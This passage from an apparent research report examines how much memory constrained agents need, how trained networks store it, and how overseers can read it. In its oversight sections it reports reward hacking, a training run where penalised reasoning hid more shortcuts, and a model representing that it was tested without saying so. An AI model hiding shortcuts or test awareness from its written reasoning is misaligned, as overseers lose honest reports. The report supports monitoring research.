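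Richens and colleagues prove a clearer result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Suppose a robot often has to push a jammed door, and we want to know how often the door opens. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a left button and then succeed if at most k of its next 100 pushes open the door, or press a right button and then succeed if more than k do. We repeat the offer for every k from 0 to 100. If a competent robot switches from right to left at about k = 30, we can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

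The same method recovers the probability of every transition in the environment. If the agent does as well as possible on all goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most 7 percentage points. If it succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent, the estimate is off by at most 10 points. An agent that only pursues immediate outcomes needs no such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices provide no information about these probabilities.

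A world model of this kind can be a fixed part of the agent's rules, like a map printed in a manual. It doesn't have to change during a run, so it isn't memory in the sense of a record of the past. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. In the proof, the optimal policy presses the correct button and then moves completely at random. It needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has made its first move, no matter how detailed a model we can recover from its choices.

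This works even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world at all.

### Two domains and one fork

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study the record an agent builds up during a run. The agent can see its state and goal, but it must work in several domains with different rules, and nobody tells it which one it is in. In their test environment, for example, the "up" and "down" controls may be swapped.

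The theorem concerns pairs of domains that meet two conditions:

- In both domains, every policy that does well enough reaches the same state, called a bottleneck, with probability at least ρ. It may get there at different times in the two domains.
- At the bottleneck, the good actions in one domain are all bad in the other. In each domain, every good action is worth at least g more than every other action.

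Let ε be the most that the agent may lose in either domain compared with the best policy for that domain. Future rewards count for less, so a loss after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent reaches the bottleneck after t steps and chooses a bad action there with probability w. Each bad choice costs at least g, so the agent loses at least ργᵗgw overall.
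2. It may lose at most ε, so w is at most ε/(ργᵗg).
3. In the first domain, the agent therefore almost always takes an action that is good there. In the second domain it almost never takes one of those actions, because they are all bad there.
4. The state and the goal are the same in both cases, so only the agent's memory can account for the difference in its choices.

The result is a lower limit on the total variation distance between the contents of the agent's memory in the two domains. This distance is 0 if the memory has the same distribution in both, and 1 if its contents always reveal the domain. If the agent reaches the bottleneck after t₁ steps in one domain and t₂ in the other, the distance is at least:

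1 − ε/(ργ^t₁ g) − ε/(ργ^t₂ g)

Suppose the agent always reaches the bottleneck after one step, the discount factor is 0.8 and the value gap is 0.5. Each fraction is then ε/0.4. The last column below shows how often someone who could read the memory perfectly would identify the domain if both domains were equally likely.

| Largest permitted error | Distance at least | Correct identification at least |
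|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |

The first row can't be improved. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the bottleneck needs no memory of the domain, and it loses 0.5 half the time, an expected loss of 0.2 after discounting.

The result holds however the agent stores its memory and whether or not it calculates probabilities, but it requires that no action be good in both domains. Yamin and colleagues point out that if one action is close enough to the best in both, the agent can take it without knowing which domain it is in.

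A memory that tells two domains apart doesn't necessarily contain a model of either. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can reconstruct the local rules from the memory if it also contains enough information to predict the values of a range of additional goals, each of which tests what one action does.

### The fork in a simulated grid

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor forks into one arm going up and another going down. The agent must reach the end of one of them, and in half the cases the vertical controls are swapped. They trained each type of agent eight times, for 5,000 episodes each. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the domain from the agent's internal activity at the fork.

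| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, first visit | Probe accuracy, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 48% | 50% |
| Sees its last three steps | 88% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 48% | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 48% | 100% |

A recurrent network's memory is a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next. When agents first reach the fork, they have had no chance to test the vertical controls, so no memory could reveal the domain. After trying an arm and coming back, agents with memory nearly always have the domain stored in it.

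When told the domain, an agent without memory succeeded every time, but a recurrent network succeeded only 78% of the time, no better than the same kind of network that wasn't told. The recurrent agents' failures may therefore come more from training difficulties than from missing information.

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing the same arm, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back into the corridor. The 50% ceiling that Yamin and colleagues describe for agents without memory holds only for those that always make the same choice in the same cell. An agent that chose at random could do better given enough time, because it could tell from its position that it had entered the wrong arm and turn back.

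The experiment fits the theorem only loosely. An agent can't tell the domains apart on its first visit, so it can't make the error small enough for the theorem to apply. Later visits don't meet the bottleneck condition, because a policy designed for a known domain would take the correct arm and never return. The experiment does show that successful agents remember the result of their first attempt.

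### Bets about the future

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces hidden domains with pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose a kitchen robot sees a pan on the counter. The pan may have come from the hob or the cupboard, and it looks the same either way. The robot has to bet on whether its sensor would read above 60 degrees if it touched the pan. Say the chance is 90% if the pan came from the hob and 10% if it came from the cupboard.

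If the robot's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet "hot" with the same probability q each time. It wins with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) after the first history and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) after the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so it wins half its bets on average, whatever q is. A robot that remembered where the pan came from would win 90% of its bets, so the forgetful robot's success rate is 44% lower in relative terms.

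If two histories have opposite correct bets, each winning with probability at least 1/2 + m, an agent that merges them loses at least 2m/(1 + 2m) of the achievable success, averaged over the pair. An agent with low average regret therefore can't do this often. For example, if its average regret is 2%, it can merge histories whose opposite correct bets each win with probability 90% in at most 4.5% of the test.

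Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does reasonably well on every goal. Nayebi assumes only that it does well on average, and he allows random choices and incomplete observations. But under these weaker assumptions, what the agent must remember depends on what the test contains. If no bet depends on whether the pan held soup or rice, the robot can forget which it was without incurring any regret. It may still remember, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

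Even when a fact is relevant, an agent may need only a coarse record of it. A robot that bets at even odds only has to know whether the pan is more likely hot than not, so a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same bet. Nayebi proves that even optimal choices on such bets don't generally reveal the probabilities.

The probabilities become recoverable if the robot has to choose between betting on the pan and entering lotteries with various known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 5 percentage points. This more demanding test requires the robot to distinguish histories that it could have merged when it only bet at even odds.

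### When memory is too small

An agent with too few memory states has to merge some histories, and the loss depends on which ones it merges. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives an exact rule for a single decision. For any permitted loss, a group of histories can share a memory state exactly when, for every history in the group, the same action comes within that loss of the best one, regardless of how similar the histories are otherwise.

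Suppose an assistant learns in conversation which of four dishes is a guest's favourite, and later orders dinner for that guest. The favourite is worth 1 point, the other three dishes are worth nothing, and a plain curry is worth 0.8 to every guest. If the assistant is allowed to lose 0.2 points, it needs no memory, because it can always order the curry. If it must lose less than that, it needs four memory states, or two bits. Two or three states don't reduce the worst-case loss at all, because at least two favourites would share a state.

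With a larger menu, the best grouping of histories into memory states can be hard to find. The paper proves that deciding whether K memory states can keep the loss within a given limit is NP-hard. Checking pairs of histories isn't enough, because any two of three histories may be able to share a state even when all three can't.

Extra states also give the agent more to learn if it has to learn by trial and error. Over T decisions with A possible actions, the total regret in the hardest cases is at least proportional to T times the unavoidable loss with K states, plus √(AKT). More memory reduces the unavoidable loss but increases the second term, which doubles when the number of states quadruples.

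The paper also tests a memory system for language models that splits a memory slot only when the data show that its contents require different answers. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the system retrieved 83% of the relevant evidence, compared with 66% for similarity-based retrieval. Its overall score with GPT-4o-mini was 0.911, slightly above the best competing system's 0.888.

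For tasks with many steps, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, derive a lower bound on the loss of any agent with B bits of memory. The bound is the product of the loss from a wrong action, the chance of reaching a situation where memory matters, and a measure of the uncertainty that remains after the agent has used its memory and current observation. If the current observation is enough to choose the right action, the bound is zero.

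In one of their examples, the bound is exact. A robot drifts around a ring of K positions and earns 1 point whenever it reports its position correctly. With probability q a reading shows the position, and otherwise it shows only the latest movement. The unavoidable loss is:

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2ᴮ/K)

The formula gives the following results for 16 positions, q = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The highest possible total is 10 points.

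| Bits of memory | Points lost | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.22 | 5.78 |
| 1 | 3.94 | 6.06 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 6.63 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 |

The first bit adds only 0.28 points, while the fourth adds 2.25. A robot allowed only a small loss therefore needs almost as much memory as a perfect one.

Many standard test problems need little memory. Kutay and colleagues built controllers with two to four bits for 11 of them. On five, the controllers' average score equalled that of a planner that tracked the full belief state. On the hardest, a four-bit controller scored 0.60, compared with 2.08 for the planner.

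The amount of memory an agent needs can also change during a run. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates the least memory needed to imitate another agent's choices exactly. On a corridor task, this minimum is 0, 1, 2 and then 1 bits as the episode goes on. The agent can forget a fact once no later choice depends on it.

### From regret to safety constraints

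These theorems limit regret, while a safety constraint limits how often something bad may happen. One way to connect the two is to treat a violation as a mistake with a large penalty. Suppose the wrong arm of the fork causes an accident with a penalty of 10 points instead of 0.5. With a permitted error of 0.1, and the same reach probability and discount as before, the minimum distance between the two memory distributions rises from 0.5 to 0.975.

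The link does not depend on assigning a penalty to accidents, because the end of the proof by Yamin and colleagues uses only the probability of a bad action. If no action at the fork is safe in both domains, and the agent chooses an unsafe one with probability at most δ in either domain, the distance must be at least 1 − 2δ. This bound is an inference from their proof, not a theorem they state. If both domains are equally likely, standard information theory also gives a minimum amount of information about the domain that the memory must carry.

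| Permitted chance of an unsafe action | Distance at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.19 bits |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.71 bits |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 bits |
| 0% | 1 | 1 bit |

In this case, a stricter safety guarantee requires an agent of any design to carry more information. But the requirement never exceeds one bit, and it exists only because no action is safe in both domains.

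Often there is a safe option, such as stopping. Suppose the correct arm earns 1 point, stopping earns 0.7 and an accident loses 100. An agent that always stops never has an accident and needs no memory. The value gap in the theorem is the 0.3 points between the correct arm and stopping, and it stays the same even if the accident penalty rises to a million points. The agent needs memory only to earn those extra 0.3 points, just as the inspection robot needed its dose counter only to earn points in the reactor room. An agent that can avoid the fork doesn't need the memory either.

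A finite penalty also can't replace a guarantee that must hold with probability one. With a penalty of 10 and a permitted error of 0.1, the agent can still have an accident on up to 1.25% of its visits to the fork. As with Sauté, the guarantee would require an infinite penalty, which Yamin and colleagues exclude by assuming bounded rewards.

Nayebi's version has a different weakness, which is that regret on a bet depends on the odds and not on the consequences of being wrong. A wrong bet about a gas leak counts the same as a wrong bet about a warm pan at the same odds. Safety questions may also make up a small part of the test. If they are 1% of the bets, an agent could merge every pair of histories with opposite 90% safety bets and add only 0.44 percentage points to its average regret. An agent with an average regret of 2% may therefore remember nothing relevant to safety. A designer would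 have to measure regret on the safety questions separately.

### How much, where and how readable

A single pair of domains requires at most one bit of memory, but many pairs together can require far more, as with the repair technician whose number of memory states doubled with each extra test. These figures are minimums, and an agent that meets them may also remember much that it doesn't need.

The theorems don't specify where the memory must be. In ForkWorld, the agent with the highest success rate among those with memory received its last three steps as an input, which anyone could read. If a sign at the fork showed which domain the agent was in, the two situations would look different, and the agent wouldn't need to remember anything.

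The theorems also don't specify a format for memory. Nayebi proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same test, and neither makes any distinction it doesn't need, their memories divide the tested histories into the same groups, though each agent may label those groups differently. One could store "hot" as a 1 in a marked register, while another could spread it across thousands of numbers in a network. Both satisfy the theorem, but they pose very different problems for an overseer.

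The proof by Yamin and colleagues implies one way to read the memory, because the agent's choices at the fork depend on it. An overseer who can copy the memory, place the agent at the fork and run its policy can infer the domain from what the agent does. In the earlier example with an error of 0.02, this inference would be right at least 95% of the time. But the overseer has to know which situation to test. This method won't find a remembered fact that affects the agent's behaviour only in situations nobody thinks to test.

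## What trained networks store and how well it can be read

An overseer who doesn't know which situations to test can try to read an agent's memory directly. How hard this is depends on where the agent stores that memory.

### Where an agent can keep a record

A recurrent network keeps its record of earlier inputs in the numbers it carries forward. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, looks back over the text in its context. It saves intermediate results for each token in an attention cache to avoid recalculating them. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, and agents on long tasks often keep notes or files that outlast the context.

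| Place | Can an overseer rebuild it from a full log? | Can a person read it as it stands? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent activations | Yes, with the weights and any random numbers | No |
| Attention cache | Yes, with the weights and the text | No, but the text behind it is readable |
| Written reasoning | It is part of the log | Yes, though it may leave things out |
| Notes and files | Yes, if the log keeps every version | Yes, unless the agent writes in code |

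The attention cache is large, but it holds nothing about the past that isn't in the text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that a transformer's activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that position. One of the models they study, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, so it calculates 131,072 numbers for every token, or about 2 million bits at 16 bits per number. But each new token adds at most 18 bits of information about the past, because it comes from a vocabulary of 250,000.

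An overseer with the weights and the whole text, including any written reasoning, can therefore recompute the cache. This produces the same 131,072 numbers per token, but someone still has to work out what they represent.

A transformer may not need to store a running total. Suppose a language-model agent has 100 dollars to spend and every purchase appears in its context. It can recompute the total from that text before each decision. This stops working when the context fills up and the software deletes or condenses the older part. After that, the agent loses the total unless a summary or note records it.

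### Learned counters and extracted machines

Recurrent networks can't look back at earlier input, so they have to keep a count in their activations. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tested whether they learn to do this. One task was to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. No machine with a finite number of states can do this for every length, because each possible number of a's needs its own state.

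One study compared two common network designs, the LSTM and the GRU. An LSTM can count by adding 1 to one of its internal numbers at each a and subtracting 1 at each b. A GRU mixes old and new values in a way that keeps every number between −1 and 1, so longer counts must be represented by smaller differences between values. After training on strings with up to 100 a's, the LSTM handled strings with up to 256, and one of its internal values rose and fell with the count. The GRU made mistakes even at lengths within its training range.

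The LSTM's counter was easy to find because the researchers knew what to look for and the network happened to keep it in a few of its numbers. For a less obvious record, one can try to replace the whole network with a small machine. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2018) did this with game-playing policies in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*:

1. Train a recurrent network to play as usual.
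2. Insert a small extra network that forces its memory into a limited set of discrete codes. Do the same for its observations.
3. Train a little more, so that the policy learns to work with the codes.
4. Let the policy play, record which code follows which, and merge codes that lead to the same behaviour.

The final machine for the video game Pong played perfectly with only three memory states and ten distinct observations. Two bits of memory are therefore enough for a perfect Pong policy, although the original network carried far more.

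The method measures how much memory is enough for a policy to work. The original network may have stored more than two bits, because the extra training changes the network and the merging step deliberately discards distinctions that never affect an action. More recent work often skips the large network and searches for a small controller from the start, as Kutay and colleagues did. Those controllers are small by design, so they can't show what an ordinary network stores.

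### Belief states in transformers

A belief state is harder to find than a count because it consists of several probabilities that change with every observation. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers trained to predict the next token (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

One of their examples shows why a predictor needs more than its next prediction. A source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. Someone who starts listening partway through doesn't know the position in the pattern. If the first two symbols are 0 and 1, the random bit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The odds for the next symbol are even in both cases, but in the first case the listener already knows that 0 and 1 will follow it, while in the second the listener must wait for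 the next symbol to learn the position.

The main experiments used sources of the same general kind, called hidden Markov models, which move at random among states that the predictor never sees and emit a token at each move. One source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An ideal predictor of this source passes through 36 belief states, which would take six bits to number. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct beliefs and checked whether beliefs that lie far apart in theory also lie far apart in the network. The match was close, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Distances between next-token predictions matched distances in the network much less well, with an R² of 0.31, so the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction.

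They also found that the pattern emerged gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled the beliefs so that each went with the wrong input. For this source, the record appeared only when they combined the activations of all the layers, so an overseer who checked only the final layer would have missed it.

Those networks had trained on the sources they were predicting. Balcells and colleagues tested six openly available language models that had mostly never seen the test sources. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes trained on 1,000 later positions and tested on 4,000 others recovered the beliefs with a best R² of between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source.

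A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Balcells and colleagues also altered the part of the activations the probe had identified. Replacing that part with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse. Their other changes kept the belief meaningful, and predictions stayed about as accurate as the untouched model's. The language models were therefore using this record.

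The activations also held more information than the models' behaviour showed. Qwen3.5-9B's output typically did about as well as a predictor that knows the source's statistics but sees only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and source, though, a simple readout trained on the activations predicted better than the model's own output, so an overseer who estimated the model's memory from its answers would have underestimated it.

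This carries over only to a limited extent. Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, and the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, did no better than a predictor that uses only the last letter on 10 of 20 sources in two of the families. The tasks also involved only prediction, with no actions to choose or constraints to meet.

Storage needn't grow as fast as the number of possible situations. Storing a full joint belief about ten independent yes-or-no facts takes 1,023 numbers, but storing a separate belief about each fact takes only ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers store beliefs separately in this way. That would help an overseer, because ten separate quantities are much easier to look for than a single representation that combines them.

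### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have trained the same kind of agent under looser and stricter constraints and measured how much memory each version used. The closest experiments each address only part of the question. Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from a policy's inputs and found that its performance dropped on one task, but they did not measure what a network stores for itself. In ForkWorld, agents with memory stored which domain they were in, but every agent faced the same task and the same standard of success.

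The inspection robot that chooses among numbered routes and then decides how long to stay would make a good test, because we already know how much memory it needs. As its anytime budget shrinks from 20 units to 0, the memory it needs rises from one state to 11 and then falls back to one. With an average budget, it doesn't need to keep track of its dose.

A researcher could train, say, 20 recurrent networks for each budget and each type of constraint. The networks would observe each unit of dose as it arrived but never the total. Three measurements would follow:

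- **Memory the agent needs.** Squeeze the network's memory into fewer and fewer discrete codes until its score falls or its violations rise.
- **Memory the agent keeps.** Train a probe to read the dose from the activations, then swap the memories of two runs with different doses and see whether the lengths of stay swap too.
- **Memory an overseer can find.** Give the activations to a reading tool that hasn't been told about radiation, and see whether it reports the dose.

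If trained networks follow the theory, the first measurement should rise and then fall as the budget shrinks. If strict training makes networks more complicated in general, the measurement would keep rising instead. The second measurement could differ quite a bit from the first. With a budget of 20, the robot can never overspend, but the network might still store the robot's dose because nothing in training pushed it to discard that information.

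All the networks would have to reach nearly the same fraction of the best possible score. Otherwise a drop in memory could mean that training had failed, as it may have for some of the recurrent agents in ForkWorld. Training also can't deliver a guarantee with probability one, so the strict versions would be agents with a very low rate of violations. The experiment would take few resources, and it seems odd that it is missing from the literature.

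The third measurement is the one that matters most for oversight, and the theory makes no prediction about it.

### Reading activations in late 2026

Probes are the simplest reading tools. They need labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut its designers didn't intend. The probes use little enough compute to run in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

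The need for labels is less of a problem for memory that a constraint requires. If a budget forces an agent to track its dose, an overseer knows from the theory which quantity to probe for, can take the labels from a log of past doses, and can train the probe in an afternoon. It is much harder to look for a record that the task doesn't require and that nobody has thought of.

Other tools are designed to read activations without a preset list of concepts to look for. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which concepts a model represents in its middle layers by averaging how small changes in an activation would affect later computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, handles each group separately and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate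 quantities in a model's reasoning. They present this as an early result, comparable to a lab meeting talk.

A more ambitious tool translates activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the model they want to read:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
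2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The information has to pass through the text, so an empty description gives a poor reconstruction. But the reward doesn't require the description to be true, or even to mean the same thing to a human reader as it does to the second copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main examples with independent methods.

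During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't write this down. Under this report's definition, that information is hidden state for anyone without the tool. Investigating agents with the tool also did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

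It is less clear how well such translations would recover an exact counter. A description like "close to the radiation limit" might be enough to reconstruct most of an activation without distinguishing 8 units from 9, and for a robot with a budget of 10, that difference determines how much longer it can stay. A probe trained on the dose would probably recover the count better, while the translator is better for discovering that the network tracks a dose at all.

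Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

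Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Hardly any neurons in the last layer of an old image model were easy to interpret. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, make 99–100% of them easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, a network's memory would be much less opaque than its size suggests, though working out what a particular pattern of activity records about the past would take more than understanding each neuron.

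### Penalising the written record

An overseer can read a model's written reasoning directly, which makes it the most convenient record the overseer has. This record is useful only as long as the model writes down what it is doing.

Google published some evidence of how training can spoil a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

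| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model used less shortcut terminology while apparently taking more shortcuts. If the second and third rows describe the same solutions, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to about 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to about 80. The 61% drop in terminology therefore overstates how much went unmentioned, since nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end still came with some mention.

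In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's thoughts, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the change in the other run, although the comparison covers only two runs. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This mechanism differs from the one in the memory theorems. A coding model that skips the real work and hard-codes the expected answers needs the same information whether or not it mentions the trick. The penalty changed how much the model disclosed, but not how much the task required it to remember. Conversely, a robot under a strict radiation budget needs its counter even if training rewards it for reporting the dose at every step.

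Penalizing shortcuts is easy to confuse with setting a strict goal because the penalty looks like a safety measure. A developer who adds such penalties can end up with an agent that hides more, and might blame the strict goal. But the developer could keep the goal just as strict and penalize only the agent's actions.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist. Rauno Arike replied that this model seems to be an outlier in several ways. A high score means the overseer has to rely more on the model's inclination to write openly and less on its inability to do otherwise, though it isn't evidence of concealment.

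### Reasoning without words

An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. Written reasoning serves as working memory for such calculations, and an overseer can read it.

The more a model can compute between tokens, the less it needs written reasoning as memory. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is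 working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Some of the change may come from the design of the network. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, in which each token can pass through the same layers several times. If a 32-layer network runs its middle 20 layers five times, each token passes through 112 layers instead of 32, and the network does this extra computation without writing any extra text.

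Recurrent depth gives a model more room to calculate, which isn't the same as more memory of past events. If the model still produces ordinary tokens, its activations depend only on the text, so replaying the text reproduces them. But the overseer loses the written list of intermediate results. A dose counter that used to appear as "total so far: 7" might exist only as a pattern in the activations, recalculated each time the model needs it.

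A system could go further and pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next. The transcript would then no longer contain the working memory. The developer could save the vectors, which would take little storage. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 8 kilobytes, so a thousand steps take about 8 megabytes. The developer would again need probes and translators to read them.

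## Keeping the required state outside the agent

An ordinary program outside the agent can keep the record that a constraint requires and show it to the agent before each action. Anyone with access to the program can then read the record, so a developer doesn't have to look for it in the agent's activations.

### Moving the memory without changing the policy

A designer can move a finite-memory policy's update rule into a separate program, called a monitor, and pass the current memory state to the agent as an extra input. The agent keeps only the rule for choosing actions, so it is memoryless on the combined environment and memory state.

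The agent behaves exactly as it would with a private record, because the acting and update rules haven't changed. Every guarantee therefore carries over.

*RECREG* (2026) applies this to safety rules that depend on the past. It pairs each state of the environment with the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule. The chance of breaking the rule then equals the chance of reaching a pair marked "unsafe". If the agent must never break the rule, the procedure for removing bad states works on the pairs and gives a memoryless policy.

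A monitor's record is readable because a person chose what it stores and wrote the rule for updating it. Moving a record outside the agent doesn't always make it readable. A file of saved vectors, for example, is as hard to interpret as the network that produced them.

The agent itself can also write to the external memory. *The act of remembering* (2020) gives a general definition of such memory and notes that a memoryless agent using it can match the best policy if the memory is expressive enough. But the agent then decides what each bit means, and an overseer who sees 1011 may not know what it records. The agent also has more to learn, because, as Peshkin and colleagues point out, letting it set all L memory bits with every action multiplies the number of possible actions by 2ᴸ. With ten bits, four ordinary actions become 4,096.

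### One refund per order

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues for putting a deterministic layer of control around a language-model agent. He works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a layer. The agent can reach its tools only through a gateway that checks every request. One of his example rules is that an order can be refunded only once, and never for more than its purchase price.

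The gateway could enforce the rule like this:

1. The agent asks to refund an order.
2. The gateway refuses if the order is already marked as refunded or the amount is above the price.
3. Otherwise it marks the order and sends the payment.
4. If the payment company confirms that the payment failed, the gateway removes the mark.

The gateway has to check and mark the order in one uninterrupted operation. Otherwise two requests for the same order could both pass the check before either payment went through. The whole record is a table like this one:

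| Order | Price paid | Refunded? |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | $40 | Yes |
| 1002 | $15 | No |
| 1003 | $220 | No |

With 1,000 orders, the last column has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. A smaller record would not be enough if the gateway has to allow the first refund for each order and refuse the second. Any two sets of refunded orders differ in at least one order, and the gateway must allow the next refund request for that order in one case and refuse it in the other. Each set therefore needs its own memory state.

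Yet the column takes up only 125 bytes, and any employee can read it. The rule is also easy to check. Each order has only two memory states and doesn't affect the others, so checking the rule for one order checks it for all of them.

Brooker also gives a sample policy that lets a refund agent issue any refund below $500. The policy checks only the user and the amount, so on its own it would allow ten refunds of the same order. The gateway or the refund tool also has to keep the information in the last column of the table.

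### Where designers keep the record

Designers have several ways to keep such a record outside the agent, and they guarantee different things.

| Mechanism | What it stores | Who updates it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget shown in the input | Amount used and amount left | Software around the agent | Nothing, unless the software also blocks overspending |
| Automaton compiled from a rule | Progress through the rule, plus any counts | A monitor, at each tool call | No call breaks the rule as written |
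| Shield against any harm | Nothing beyond the present state | Nobody | No harm, if the model of the environment is right |
| Shield with a permitted risk | Risk taken or risk still allowed | The shield, at each step | Depends on the design |
| Gateway around the agent | Whatever its rules need, such as one bit per order | The gateway | Every action that passes through it obeys the rules |

### Showing a budget and enforcing it

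*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows a language-model agent each tool's used and remaining budget in every round. The agent doesn't have to calculate these amounts, but it can still exceed its budget. In tests reported in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini exceeded its budget in 32.8% of tasks even though the prompt included the costs.

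More capable agents don't necessarily manage budgets much better. Lin, Wang and colleagues (*BAGEN*, 2026) had five leading agents estimate their remaining budget as they worked and raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its budget awareness was only about 0.35.

To guarantee that the agent stays within the budget, the software has to block any action that would exceed it. The agent may then not need to see the counter. Suppose the inspection robot always tries to enter the reactor room, and a lock connected to a dosimeter keeps it out once it has absorbed 1 unit. The robot earns the same 5 points as the best policy, with no counter and no view of the dosimeter. It would need to see the dosimeter only if it had to plan ahead, for example to choose between the reactor room and a job elsewhere before reaching the door.

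### Turning written rules into automata

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which compiles written rules into automata that check each tool call before it runs. A language model helps draft the formal rules, and people review them. To enforce the rule "no refund before a policy check", the automaton needs two working states, "not checked" and "checked". It blocks refunds in the first state and moves to the second when the agent checks the policy.

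ContrAgent keeps counts separately, so a limit of 10,000 calls doesn't add 10,000 states to an automaton. Xiao and colleagues built four short sequences of calls that break a rule even though each call is acceptable on its own, such as three transfers when the limit is two. ContrAgent catches all four, while a guard without memory misses them.

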